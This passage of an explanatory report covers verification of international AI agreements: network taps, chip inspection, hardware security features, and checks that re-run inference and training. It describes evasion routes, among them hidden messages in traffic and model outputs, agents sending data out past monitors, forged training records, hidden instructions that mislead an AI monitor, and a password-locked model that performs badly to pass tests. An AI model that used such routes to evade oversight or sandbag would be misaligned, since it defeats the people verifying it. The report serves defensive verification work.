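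Storage costs more than the taps but is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 chips would produce up to 1.26 million terabytes of records a year, enough to fill 45,000 hard drives. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. At one hash per 100 packets, the Verifier would need to store only about 2,000 terabytes.

As of April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had tested their design only in a computer simulation. It handled 39 megabits per second, about 2,500 times slower than a typical data-centre link. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because others have already built the separate parts in faster hardware. In 2020, researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from passing traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues cite this as evidence that such devices can run at 100 gigabits per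 second. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, partly so that regulators can catch traders who hide what they are doing.

A simulation cannot show how often two real devices would disagree by accident, or whether they would withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence agency. Cankaya and colleagues think a small hardware demonstration would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

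### Traffic between chips

A tap at the edge can capture the results of forbidden work as they leave, but it does not directly reveal the work itself. To see that work, the Verifier would need access to the traffic between chips, which is too large to record in full. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap between servers or chips would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds.

Cankaya's research note proposes taking random samples instead. In its example, the links from one 256-chip pod to other pods can carry 205 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times the pod's traffic with the outside world. A splitter on every link would feed an optical switch, which would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2% of the pod's price. A small sample can be useful because the updates that chips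 exchange during training are practically unique, so the Verifier could check whether a captured piece came from the declared training run.

This method has several practical problems:

- A splitter diverts 5–10% of the light, and many links have little to spare. The loss would make some of them fail more often.
- Inside the newest racks, chips communicate over copper wires, which a splitter cannot copy. The makers of switches or signal boosters would have to redesign their products.
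- Some pods are very large. Google's can hold more than 9,000 chips, so a developer could train a leading model without sending anything past a tap between pods.
- Taps for 15 million H100-equivalents would need about 390,000 optical switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and a forecast puts production at more than 50,000 in 2029. Liang's figures imply that the world already had about three times as many chips in July 2026.

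The research note therefore recommends placing taps first at the edge of the data centre, then on the links to storage, and then between pods over several years. Storage taps would show when chips load a model or save a new one, and Cankaya thinks they could hash all this traffic. For inference, the boundary can be as small as a single pod. Training is harder to monitor because the boundary has to either enclose every chip in the run or cut across links that carry enormous amounts of data.

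### Encrypted traffic

Internet traffic usually arrives encrypted, but companies often decrypt it before it reaches the AI chips. A tap placed after decryption can record readable data. If the traffic is still encrypted at the tap, the tap can hash the encrypted data. The Prover then stores the keys and gives them to the checking data centre once the connection has ended and they are no longer in use. The two sides would have to generate the keys jointly, because a Prover that chose them freely could hide messages in them.

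This does not work if the chips hide their encryption keys even from their owner. Nvidia is extending this feature, part of what is called confidential computing, to the links between its chips. It protects customers from a dishonest data-centre operator, but it also prevents any operator from decrypting its own records. An agreement could require operators to turn the feature off on links with taps. The taps would replace some of the lost protection by recording any attempt to take customers' data out of the building.

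### Hidden messages

A Prover can also hide information in traffic that looks normal. Data centres send many details that nobody can check exactly, such as the last digits of a temperature reading or the precise moment a packet leaves. The tap would record these details, but the Verifier would take them for noise. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device to reduce this risk. It would hold packets briefly, overwrite any values the sender could have chosen freely, and release the packets in a fixed order on a fixed schedule. An agreement could also limit how many temperature readings and similar details a site sends.

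The words an AI model writes are the biggest remaining channel. Models choose words partly at random, and small rounding errors mean that an honest rerun may not give exactly the same text. A check that tolerates these differences leaves the Prover about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. This adds up to 40 megabits per second at a site with 200,000 busy chips. The table compares this worst case with two other estimates:

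| Channel | Capacity | Time to send a page of text | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in AI output | 40 megabits per second | Under a millisecond | 2.3 days |
| All traffic, under strict rules | 100 bits per second | 4 minutes | 2,500 years |
| Faked hardware failures | 1,000 bits per day | 24 days | 22 million years |

The middle row is a rough guess from Cankaya's research note for a site with 100,000 chips, and nobody has tested it on real traffic. If it is about right, taps could stop a Prover from removing a secretly trained model, but not from asking a forbidden question inside the data centre and sending out a short answer. Cankaya and colleagues consider it futile to block every bit, and would rely on other evidence about what the chips are computing. Reaching even 100 bits per second depends on making AI calculations almost exactly repeatable, which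 requires rules for software.

### AI that uses the internet

The boundary works best when a model receives a question, does all its work inside and sends back an answer. An AI agent that browses the web sends requests to outside computers and acts on what they return. The tap records each request and reply but not what the outside computer did in between, so an agent could pass part of a forbidden task to a machine the Verifier cannot monitor. It could also send data out in its requests. Harack and colleagues warn that these problems may be impossible to solve, and say that their scheme cannot by itself verify this kind of work. An agreement could restrict agents to websites and tools stored inside the boundary, but that would make them much less useful.

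### Making sense of the record

Even a complete and honest record has to be interpreted. Besides AI replies, the traffic at the edge of a data centre includes software updates, file transfers and engineers' maintenance sessions. A large outgoing file could be a routine backup or a forbidden model. The Prover lists which it is, but the Verifier needs a way to test that list. In Cankaya's working paper, the checking computers would ideally use the incoming traffic and the declared work to derive everything that leaves the data centre. Cankaya asks network engineers how far this is feasible.

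Data from inside the data centre is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could work out from the declared program what the taps should have recorded and compare that with the actual recordings, or try to reconstruct the program from the recorded data. They call the task of confirming that a cluster ran only the declared program "an unsolved problem".

The second premise of Harack and colleagues' argument therefore holds for the network equipment but not for the data it carries. Two rival states could both understand a glass splitter and a hashing circuit, and arrange them so that neither had to trust the other's device. They could use this equipment to establish which data crossed a boundary, but the data's meaning depends on the processors and software that produced it, which are far more complicated than the network.

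## Why processors resist inspection, and how trust can be placed elsewhere

An inspector can trace a cable to learn what it can carry and where, but a processor runs whatever program its owner loads, and examining it afterwards will not show which one it ran. A Verifier could learn a great deal if the chip kept an accurate record of its own work, but someone would then have to check that the chip was recording accurately.

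### Looking inside a chip

Leading AI chips have tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image such a chip without destroying it. X-ray researchers have imaged areas of modern chips in three dimensions without stripping the layers, but those areas were a fraction of a millimetre across, while an H100's processor die is nearly three centimetres wide.

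Engineers can inspect a chip by destroying it, as chip companies do when they investigate faults and patent disputes. They photograph the top layer with an electron microscope, remove it, and repeat until they reach the bottom. Software then reconstructs the circuit from the pictures. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by stripping many copies of a chip, each to a different depth, so that a laboratory can photograph all the layers in parallel. An inspector would still have to compare the reconstructed circuit with the maker's design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

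Taking one chip apart proves little about the others, because Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. Random sampling still works if a Prover would have to alter many chips, but it is expensive. If 1% of the chips were altered, inspectors would have to destroy 300 to have a 95% chance of catching one, which would cost $9 million at $30,000 each. Sampling is almost no help if the Prover needs to alter only one chip, for example to copy confidential data out of a pod.

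### Hidden changes and guarded designs

Engineers call a hidden malicious alteration to a chip a hardware Trojan. A supplier can add one to a ready-made block of circuitry that a chip designer buys. A factory can change the doping, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts, so that a transistor misbehaves even though the layout looks correct. A packaging plant can substitute a different die. A software update cannot remove any of these alterations. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, who found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

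Sampling fails if the Trojan is part of the official design, because every chip will match the others and the blueprint. Most research on hardware security assumes that the designer is honest and the factory may not be. A Chinese inspector examining an Nvidia chip, or an American examining a Huawei one, could not assume the designer was honest. The inspector would have to understand the blueprint well enough to rule out a hidden function.

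Inspectors could avoid some of this work by watching engineers design and make the chips. Harack and colleagues expect intense opposition to this, because TSMC and Nvidia owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and their home governments would see losing them as a threat to the economy and even to military security. Baker and colleagues think disclosure might do less harm than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading chips. Even so, companies would still have reason to guard their remaining secrets.

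Older and simpler chips are much easier to check. Harack and colleagues note that laboratories can reliably image chips with a single layer and much larger features. If the design is small enough, engineers may also be able to prove mathematically that it does only what its specification allows. The proof covers only the design, so inspectors would still need the images to confirm that the factory built the chip to that design.

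### Security features inside the AI chip

The on-chip route uses security features in the AI chip to report on the chip's work. Some of these features already exist, because customers who rent computers want protection from the computers' owners. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that some verification functions might therefore need only a software update.

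The features all depend on a secret key stored in the chip, like the one inspectors can use to identify it. Anyone who copies the key can forge the chip's reports, even if the rest of the system works well.

Secure boot controls what the chip runs when it starts. A small permanent program loads the system software only if an approved party has digitally signed it. The system software manages all the other programs, so an approved version could record every workload. The manufacturer is normally the approved party, but Baker and colleagues think a Verifier might be able to take over this role if the chip can cancel the manufacturer's key. Many chips let their owners switch secure boot off, so the Verifier would also need evidence that it stayed on. One option is a counter that rises whenever the chip runs unapproved software and can never go down.

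Remote attestation reports which software a chip has loaded. The chip hashes the software and signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the Verifier, who compares the hash with that of the approved version. The Verifier does not need to know where the chip is. But corrupted firmware (the lowest level of system software) could report the hash of a clean version, so the part of the chip that computes the hash must be trustworthy.

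Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the machine, where only a particular program can use it. Suppose a Verifier has secret test questions about weapons and a Prover has a secret model. Both sides read the testing program in advance, then encrypt their material so that only this program can open it. The chip runs the test and signs a "pass" or "fail" result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Ansari wrote that confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips, which would exclude large training runs. Harack and colleagues had noted earlier that Nvidia advertised its Blackwell chips as able to do this in large clusters at close to normal speed.

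Baker and colleagues would use secure boot, and optionally confidential computing, to produce a signed certificate for each workload. A certificate might confirm that certain code and data produced a certain model. The chip would also keep a count of its certificates in storage that the owner cannot alter, so the Verifier would notice if the Prover withheld one. Making sure that the certificate describes the right model is harder, because a Prover could disguise a model's weights as ordinary data.

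A licence lets a chip run at full speed only for a limited time or amount of work. Intel already uses a similar system to unlock extra functions in some of its processors. Licensing can limit even chips the Verifier has never found, because a hidden cluster would become nearly useless when its licences ran out. To prevent anyone from stockpiling licences, each renewal could require the chip to sign a new message.

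The party that issues licences could also disable a rival's computers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest a version in which the Prover issues its own licences from a few known chips, and the Verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The Verifier would learn of every renewal but could not refuse one.

| Feature | What the Verifier can conclude | Assumption about the maker | Assumption about physical access |
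|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | This chip sent the reply | It kept no copy of the key | The owner cannot extract the key |
| Secure boot | The chip started with approved software | It left no way round the check | The owner cannot make the chip skip the check |
| Remote attestation | The chip loaded a particular version of the software | The measuring circuit is accurate | The owner cannot forge the report |
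| Confidential computing | The agreed program produced the result without exposing the data | The protected area has no hidden entrance | Nobody can read or change the data during the calculation |
| Licence | An unlicensed chip cannot run at full speed | It built in no secret override | The owner cannot disable the limit |

### How secure the features are

The assumptions about physical access are especially doubtful, because the Prover would have the chips in its own buildings for years. Nvidia did not intend the confidential computing in its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat several of these protections. Cameras and seals would make such attacks riskier for the Prover, but the Verifier would then rely on the cameras and seals as well as the chip.

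Some attackers have not needed to open the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and protecting keys. Secure boot has improved on iPhones, though. Users often bypassed it in the early 2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone years without an update.

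Baker and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for AI chips because the same chip does the work and reports on it. Customers pay for speed, so a manufacturer has little reason to delay or slow a product for the sake of a treaty. A mistake in the silicon is usually permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect current features to be hackable but say they may be good enough.

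### Putting trust in separate devices

The off-chip approach treats the AI chip as untrusted and puts verification into separate devices around it. An enclosure limits the paths data can take in or out, and the devices monitor those paths. The enclosure might hold a single chip, a pod or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures need fewer devices but reveal less about what each chip is doing.

A sensor or a circuit that calculates hashes does not have to be as fast as an AI chip, so engineers can build it with an older manufacturing process that produces features large enough for inspectors to image. Two rival states could also make the device together at an older factory, which has fewer valuable secrets to protect. American and Soviet teams worked together on equipment for nuclear verification during the Cold War.

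A chip that is easy to understand is also easier to modify. Harack and colleagues warn that relatively unsophisticated attackers might succeed against simple chips made with old processes. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding such a change, but the device would still need a strong enclosure or constant monitoring.

A separate device can also test an untrusted machine from outside. Baker and colleagues suggest filling most of a cluster's memory with random data, then asking for the data back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a server with 640 gigabytes of memory that returns 600 gigabytes correctly has at most 40 gigabytes left for anything else. The test works only if the Verifier can rule out that the server fetched the data from another machine, for instance by requiring very fast replies.

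### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design puts a second, programmable chip, called a guarantee processor, next to every AI chip. A tamper-proof enclosure contains both chips and the AI chip's memory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the design a FlexHEG. All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them, sign reports and, if the parties want, enforce rules.

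Guarantee processors can combine their records to reveal less about each chip. If 5,000 AI chips train a model, the processors can add up the operations and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit. The Verifier would not learn the exact total or how the developer divided the work.

If somebody tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. The enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses in it. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also suggest that the AI chip should stop working unless it receives a software update about every three months. Depending on the agreement, either the chip's owner or a group of states acting together could be allowed to change the rules.

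*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends designing the enclosure and the guarantee processor to work independently, so that different parties could make them. Outsiders who distrust the manufacturer should be able to audit the processor. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open to everyone and want all parties to monitor its production.

A FlexHEG could give the Verifier almost as much detail as features inside the AI chip would, without relying on that chip's own security. But because the guarantee processor is programmable, the parties would have to check its software and every update as well as its circuits. Anyone who could block the updates could also shut down the AI chips.

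Existing chips would be hard to convert. Baker and colleagues point out that AI chips exchange terabytes of data a second over proprietary links and share a package with their memory, so manufacturers would have to redesign the surrounding hardware to fit a device that monitors all this traffic. An enclosure around a whole server would be easier to add but reveal less. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but concede that early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules.

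### Verification without a mutually trusted chip

A FlexHEG needs a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues argue that verification can work without one, because in their network taps each side uses its own processors and checks the other's output through optical splitters. The Verifier can therefore buy its processors from suppliers it trusts and does not have to prove to the Prover that they contain no Trojans.

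This greatly reduces the problem of inspecting chips, because both sides need to understand only the splitters and other simple optical parts. Each side must still protect its own devices from sabotage. A state without a chip industry would have to get these devices from a country it trusts, and might reasonably worry about that country's interests.

Rerunning AI work to check it requires fast processors that are too complex to inspect. A Verifier could therefore leave the AI chip untrusted and control it with a simple trusted device. The device would give the chip the inputs to a declared calculation, withhold the result the Prover had declared, and then compare that result with the chip's. A corrupted chip could not simply copy the declared result, although the Prover might hide a signal in the inputs that tells the chip what to return. Repeating the calculation on chips from rival manufacturers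 would make this harder.

### Comparing the routes

| | On-chip | Off-chip |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Potentially the highest | Lower, because the Verifier has to infer what the chip did |
| Time to deploy | Several years for new functions | Perhaps several months for simple devices |
| Use with existing chips | Only if they already have suitable features | Possible for sensors and some network taps |
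| Speed lost | Small for Blackwell's confidential computing, according to Nvidia | Little for sensors, possibly much for devices that carry traffic between chips |

Baker and colleagues think on-chip functions could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error because they have direct access to the code and data, whereas a Verifier using a power sensor or network tap must infer what happened. This advantage disappears if the Prover or the manufacturer has corrupted the chip, because it can then report precise but false numbers.

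Harack and colleagues estimate that states might design, build and deploy off-chip devices after as little as several months of focused work, while new on-chip functions would take several years. The shorter estimate is plausible for a small number of simple devices. Kimpson, for example, measured electrical current on an existing Nvidia H200 with sensing hardware from the engineering company Amodo Design. A worldwide system would probably take longer, because precise checks might need a device for every chip, which could mean millions of devices and the people to install and guard them. Harack and colleagues say that the cost and timetable of large-scale network verification are still uncertain.

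The loss of speed depends on where the devices sit. A current sensor does not handle the data, and a tap at the edge of a data centre handles relatively little of it. Inside a pod, a device made with an older process might not keep up with the links between AI chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could either find a way to make fast chips together or keep the slower devices at the boundaries between pods.

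Baker and colleagues suggest that off-chip methods may suit the early years of an agreement, when a fairly large amount of unexplained computing is still tolerable. As algorithms improve, the Verifier will need greater precision, which secure on-chip functions might provide. Designers would have to start developing those functions long before the agreement depended on them.

The changeover itself could be fairly quick, because if growth continued at its recent rate, chips without the functions would be a minority within a year. An agreement that restricted chip production would leave the Verifier dependent on off-chip devices for longer.

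## Rules that make software predictable enough to check

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. A Verifier that let the Prover run any program could therefore be unable to predict how some of them would behave. An agreement can avoid much of this problem by forbidding software that is hard to check. Any departure from the permitted pattern is then a violation, whatever the reason. This is what Harack and colleagues mean by their third premise, that rules can make processors and software simpler.

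### The START precedent

A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance back to its makers. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) required the United States and the Soviet Union to broadcast these measurements uncoded, so that each side could listen to the other's tests. Harack and colleagues cite this as an example of a treaty banning an activity because it would make verification harder. With a few exceptions, any coded signal broke the rule, so an American listener could identify a Soviet violation without deciphering the signal.

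Cankaya's working paper suggests a similar rule for AI. Developers would have to build models that reason in text humans can read rather than in strings of numbers that only another model can interpret. They would give up any advantage that less readable designs might offer.

Harack and colleagues also apply the idea to ordinary computers. A general-purpose machine can run any program, but the Prover can declare that it will only send certain kinds of message, at set times, encrypted with a particular key. Suppose the machine may send one 500-byte report every hour, on the hour. A simple device on its cable can check each message's time and length, and a message at 10:07 is a violation even if its content is harmless. The Verifier does not need to know what else the machine calculates. But the rule covers only that machine, and the Prover could do forbidden work on another one, so software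 rules depend on the Verifier having found the hardware and traced its connections.

### Six rules for a data centre

| Rule | What it spares the Verifier | How a breach shows | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only approved programs and models | Analysing unknown software | The program's hash is not on the list | Waiting for approval |
| Declare the type of each job | Guessing which test to apply | The job fails the test for its type | Less freedom to mix jobs |
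| Keep to fixed configurations | Allowing for every combination of chip, software and settings | A rerun gives different results | Slower updates and tuning |
| Limit the number and complexity of declarations | Handling more than it can check | The declarations exceed the limit | Fewer or simpler experiments |
| Make calculations repeatable | Deciding whether a mismatch is an accident | Any difference in the result | From almost nothing to about 20% of speed |
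| Wipe memory on a schedule | Accounting for data left by earlier jobs | The machine returns test data late or wrongly | Idle time |

An approved list lets reviewers do the difficult analysis once, before a program runs. Harack and colleagues describe an "inference plan" that identifies a model by its hash and names the chips that will run it. That is enough to enforce a rule that only models which passed certain tests may run. A fuller plan could also limit the topics, the amount of computing per request, and what different groups of users may do. Cankaya's working paper proposes adding scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to tools, and applying the list to a company's internal use as well.

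A reviewer has to read the code, which may contain the company's most valuable discoveries. Harack and colleagues suggest a registry in which a national regulator examines each algorithm and publishes its verdict with only the hash and the owner's name, so other states don't see the code. The regulator would be embarrassed if someone later exposed a violation, but that is a weak safeguard if the government that controls the regulator is cheating, so other states would still want their own tests.

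The Verifier uses a job's declared type to decide how to check it. AI chips can also run scientific calculations, which need different tests from AI jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors where possible. Otherwise, the Verifier could rerun short stretches of a physics simulation, or a random sample of items from a large batch of, for example, possible drug designs.

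Limits on declarations prevent the Prover from overwhelming the Verifier. If the Verifier can review 200 new programs a month, the Prover could submit 20,000 slightly different ones and hide a forbidden program among them. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many declarations a state may make, how complex they may be, or both. These limits would burden honest researchers most, because they often try many small variations. An agreement could reduce the burden by exempting jobs below a certain size.

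### Wiping memory

A server could keep a forbidden model in memory from one job to the next. To prevent this, the Verifier can fill the memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back. The same test can show how much memory an untrusted machine has free. If the server returns the right data, nothing large is left from earlier jobs, and the Verifier only has to account for what enters the machine afterwards.

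Cankaya's working paper estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. A 30-minute wipe every week would take up 0.3% of the operator's computing time, and a daily one 2%.

The server must reply faster than it could fetch the data from another machine. Reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes one or two microseconds. A precise timer might detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this between servers in a cluster. Disconnecting the server from the network during the test would be more reliable. Some drives also have spare capacity that their owners cannot erase, so a small amount of data might survive.

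### Re-execution

A list of approved programs is of little use if the Prover can declare one program and run another. The Verifier can test a declaration by re-execution, which means running parts of the job again and comparing the results. It picks the parts at random after the Prover has committed to its records.

Repeating a calculation is easier than understanding everything a program could do. Baker and colleagues point out that a hidden function matters here only if it affects the work being checked, so the checker does not have to find functions that never run.

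As with swapped chips, if 0.1% of records are false, about 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the checker must be able to tell a false record from a genuine one, which is difficult with AI calculations.

### Why identical jobs give different results

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant figures. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

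An AI chip divides long sums into parts and works on them simultaneously. The way the software divides them often depends on the batch size, the number of requests the chip is handling together. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers at a busy time of day. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this in software that converts text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size altered the results by about 0.0000001 with 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 with 16-bit arithmetic, while repeated runs under the same conditions were identical.

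Such small differences matter when two words are almost equally likely to come next, because they can reverse the choice, which may change the rest of the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the most likely next word.

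A dishonest Prover could blame rounding when a rerun exposed a false record, or use the leeway to send hidden messages.

### Making results exactly repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so a rerun with the same model, software and type of chip gives exactly the same result. The routines reduced the chips' throughput by about 20%, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported similar routines for its V4 models that caused very little slowdown.

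Cankaya's own approach leaves the software alone and records the conditions in which it ran. In tests of two common inference programs on Nvidia chips, reruns matched in every bit if the checker knew five things:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, so the operator needs to log only one extra number per step. Different chips of the same model gave identical results, except when running routines in which parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. These routines appeared in only a few compressed AI models, and in one case Cankaya restored repeatability by switching to another routine. An agreement could ban them with little downside.

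Rival states may not trust each other's AI chips to do the checking, so Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. In one test on a model with 4 billion weights, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers in the comparison.

Checking this way is slow but needs few processors. Cankaya considers a sample of 3,200 conversations a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Three powerful server processors could do the basic arithmetic, and imitating the rounding would require at least ten times as many. That is negligible compared with the hardware needed to run a service that handles trillions of tokens a day.

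Exact results can also expose hidden work. If the Prover processes a secret request alongside the declared ones, the actual batch is larger than the logged batch, and the rounding often changes. With Thinking Machines' routines, batch size doesn't affect the rounding, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software in which it does. A Verifier would still need compute accounting, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave the same results, and batch size stopped affecting how the chips processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

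These experiments covered only inference on Nvidia hardware. The imitation program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya expects that extending the program to handle them will require no new kind of calculation.

### Checking despite small differences

A checker that cannot reproduce the Prover's exact conditions can use statistics. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called Token-DiFR, which makes use of the way models choose words. The model gives each possible token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*. The software adds a random number *gᵢ*, multiplied by a setting *T* called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

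*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*.

The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the Prover shares its seed, the checker can generate the same numbers and calculate

*δ* = (highest *z*) − (*z* of the token the Prover recorded).

If the checker and the Prover pick the same token, *δ* is zero. If the checker's totals are 7.31 for "cat" and 7.30 for "dog", and the Prover recorded "dog", *δ* is only 0.01 and rounding is a likely explanation. A *δ* of 2 would be suspicious. The checker averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs.

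Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. More than 98% of tokens normally matched. They then made deliberate changes, such as storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the declared 16, which a Prover could do to save computing power for hidden work. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method detected the 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Compression of only the model's temporary memory of the conversation was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

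The method was weaker when honest runs came from different types of chip. For the largest model, it could reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 only when the checker used the same type of chip and software as the Prover. A rule requiring fixed configurations would therefore make statistical checks more sensitive. A 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms in 1,000 tests of an honest Prover, so the Verifier would have to follow up each alarm with more data.

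In TOPLOC, an earlier method, the Prover sends the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's final layer, and the checker recalculates them to compare. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's standard threshold missed small changes such as compressed weights, but that the method worked much better when they trained a classifier on the same data. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, sends a random mathematical summary of the model's internal numbers, and it detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens.

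Both methods have a gap that matters for a treaty. A Prover could write any text, including a coded message, run the declared model over it and send the genuine internal numbers. The numbers would match even though the model had not chosen those words. Token-DiFR closes most of this gap because it checks whether the words are ones the model would have chosen.

| Method | What the operator provides | Cost to the operator | What the check confirms |
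|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' routines | New software for adding numbers | About 20% of output | Exact result on the same type of chip |
| Cankaya's records | Settings and batch sizes | Very small | Exact result, even on another type of processor |
| Token-DiFR | The random seed | None | Probable match, including the choice of words |
| Activation-DiFR | Summary of internal numbers | About 7 bytes per token in the hardest test | Probable match of the calculation only |
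| TOPLOC | Largest internal numbers | 32 bytes per token in the same test | Probable match of the calculation only |

### Proof-of-learning

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, repeats only parts of it. The Prover regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's current weights. The Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains from the earlier one on the declared data, and checks whether this produces the later one.

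Suppose a run has 235 segments between checkpoints. Repeating ten of them would take about 4% of the original computing. If 30% of the segments were false, the Verifier would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. A clever forger would falsify far fewer. Baker and colleagues discuss several ways to do this:

- **Joining two runs.** The Prover presents parts of two genuine runs as one. Only the segment at the join is false, so ten random checks would find it just 4% of the time. The Verifier can instead apply a cheap test to every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.
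- **Choosing the data to fit.** The Prover selects or orders the data so that training appears to lead to a model it made in another way. Random starting weights and a random data order, neither of which the Prover can control, make this much harder. The Verifier can also test whether each checkpoint remembers the data it saw last, as a genuine one should.
- **Disguising the program.** The "training" program copies finished weights that the Prover has hidden in the data.
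- **Inflating the work.** The Prover declares calculations that it never ran, or that serve no purpose, to explain chip time it spent on something else.

To stop disguised programs, an agreement could require all training code to have the same basic structure. In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, each step must have the form

new weights = old weights + *u*(gradients).

The gradients describe how changing each weight would affect the model's errors on the current data, and the Verifier can calculate them with its own program. The function *u* turns the gradients into an update. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting *u* to about 10,000 characters of code, which is far too short to contain a large model's weights. Many common training methods fit this form. The parts that run the model and measure its errors are less restricted, so the Verifier can concentrate on them. Operators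 might have to write a second version of their code for checking and show that it gives nearly the same results as the fast version.

Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and nobody has proved that they exclude every forgery. Training is also harder than inference to repeat exactly, because it more often uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer repeatable routines because these make training more stable. In some experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

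Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. The model produces its own training data during training, so nobody can shuffle the data beforehand. This removes one of the best defences from a kind of training that developers increasingly use. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the Prover is not generating the data in a way that would help it forge records, but they do not provide a tested method.

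### Approved programs with forbidden uses

A program can be on the approved list and still process forbidden data. For example, a customer could ask an approved chatbot for help with a weapon, or a company could use approved training code on biological data that the agreement prohibits. Cankaya's working paper notes that whether a model is on a list has a definite answer, but whether its output shows a forbidden use is a matter of judgement. That judgement may also depend on who is asking. Harack and colleagues point out that a request to find weaknesses in software may be legitimate from a security company and criminal from someone else.

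An approved model could also have hidden abilities. Harack and colleagues describe training code that makes a model perform badly unless the user enters a password. The model would seem weak enough to pass a test of its abilities, and re-execution would reproduce its poor answers. Inspecting the code and data might reveal the password. Strict coding rules would make this inspection easier by requiring developers to build programs from small parts with fixed behaviour. A state could also require developers to use published algorithms, but they would lose the benefit of their own discoveries.

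Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could check data by comparing its statistical patterns with those of the declared type, tracing samples to public sources, or having an AI model examine it. None of these is reliable alone, since someone could plant a hidden message in a public dataset years before the Prover used it.

AI models could also examine a random sample of conversations for forbidden uses. Cankaya's working paper argues that they need not catch every case, because a reasonable risk of being caught can deter a Prover that wants to avoid detection. The Verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat would have to fool programs that do not exist yet. But the Prover could hide instructions in a conversation to mislead the model examining it.

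This argument works for violations that happen often. If the Prover used 0.1% of its conversations for a forbidden purpose, 3,000 checks would probably include one. If only one conversation in 100 million were dangerous, the same checks would have a 0.003% chance of including it. Harack and colleagues warn that a small amount of use might be enough to help create a biological or cyber weapon, so the Verifier might have to examine most conversations rather than a sample.

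### Agents and changing software

AI agents are even harder to cover with an approved list, because they may write a new program for each task and run it immediately. The parties can approve an agent's model and scaffold in advance, but not the programs it has yet to write.

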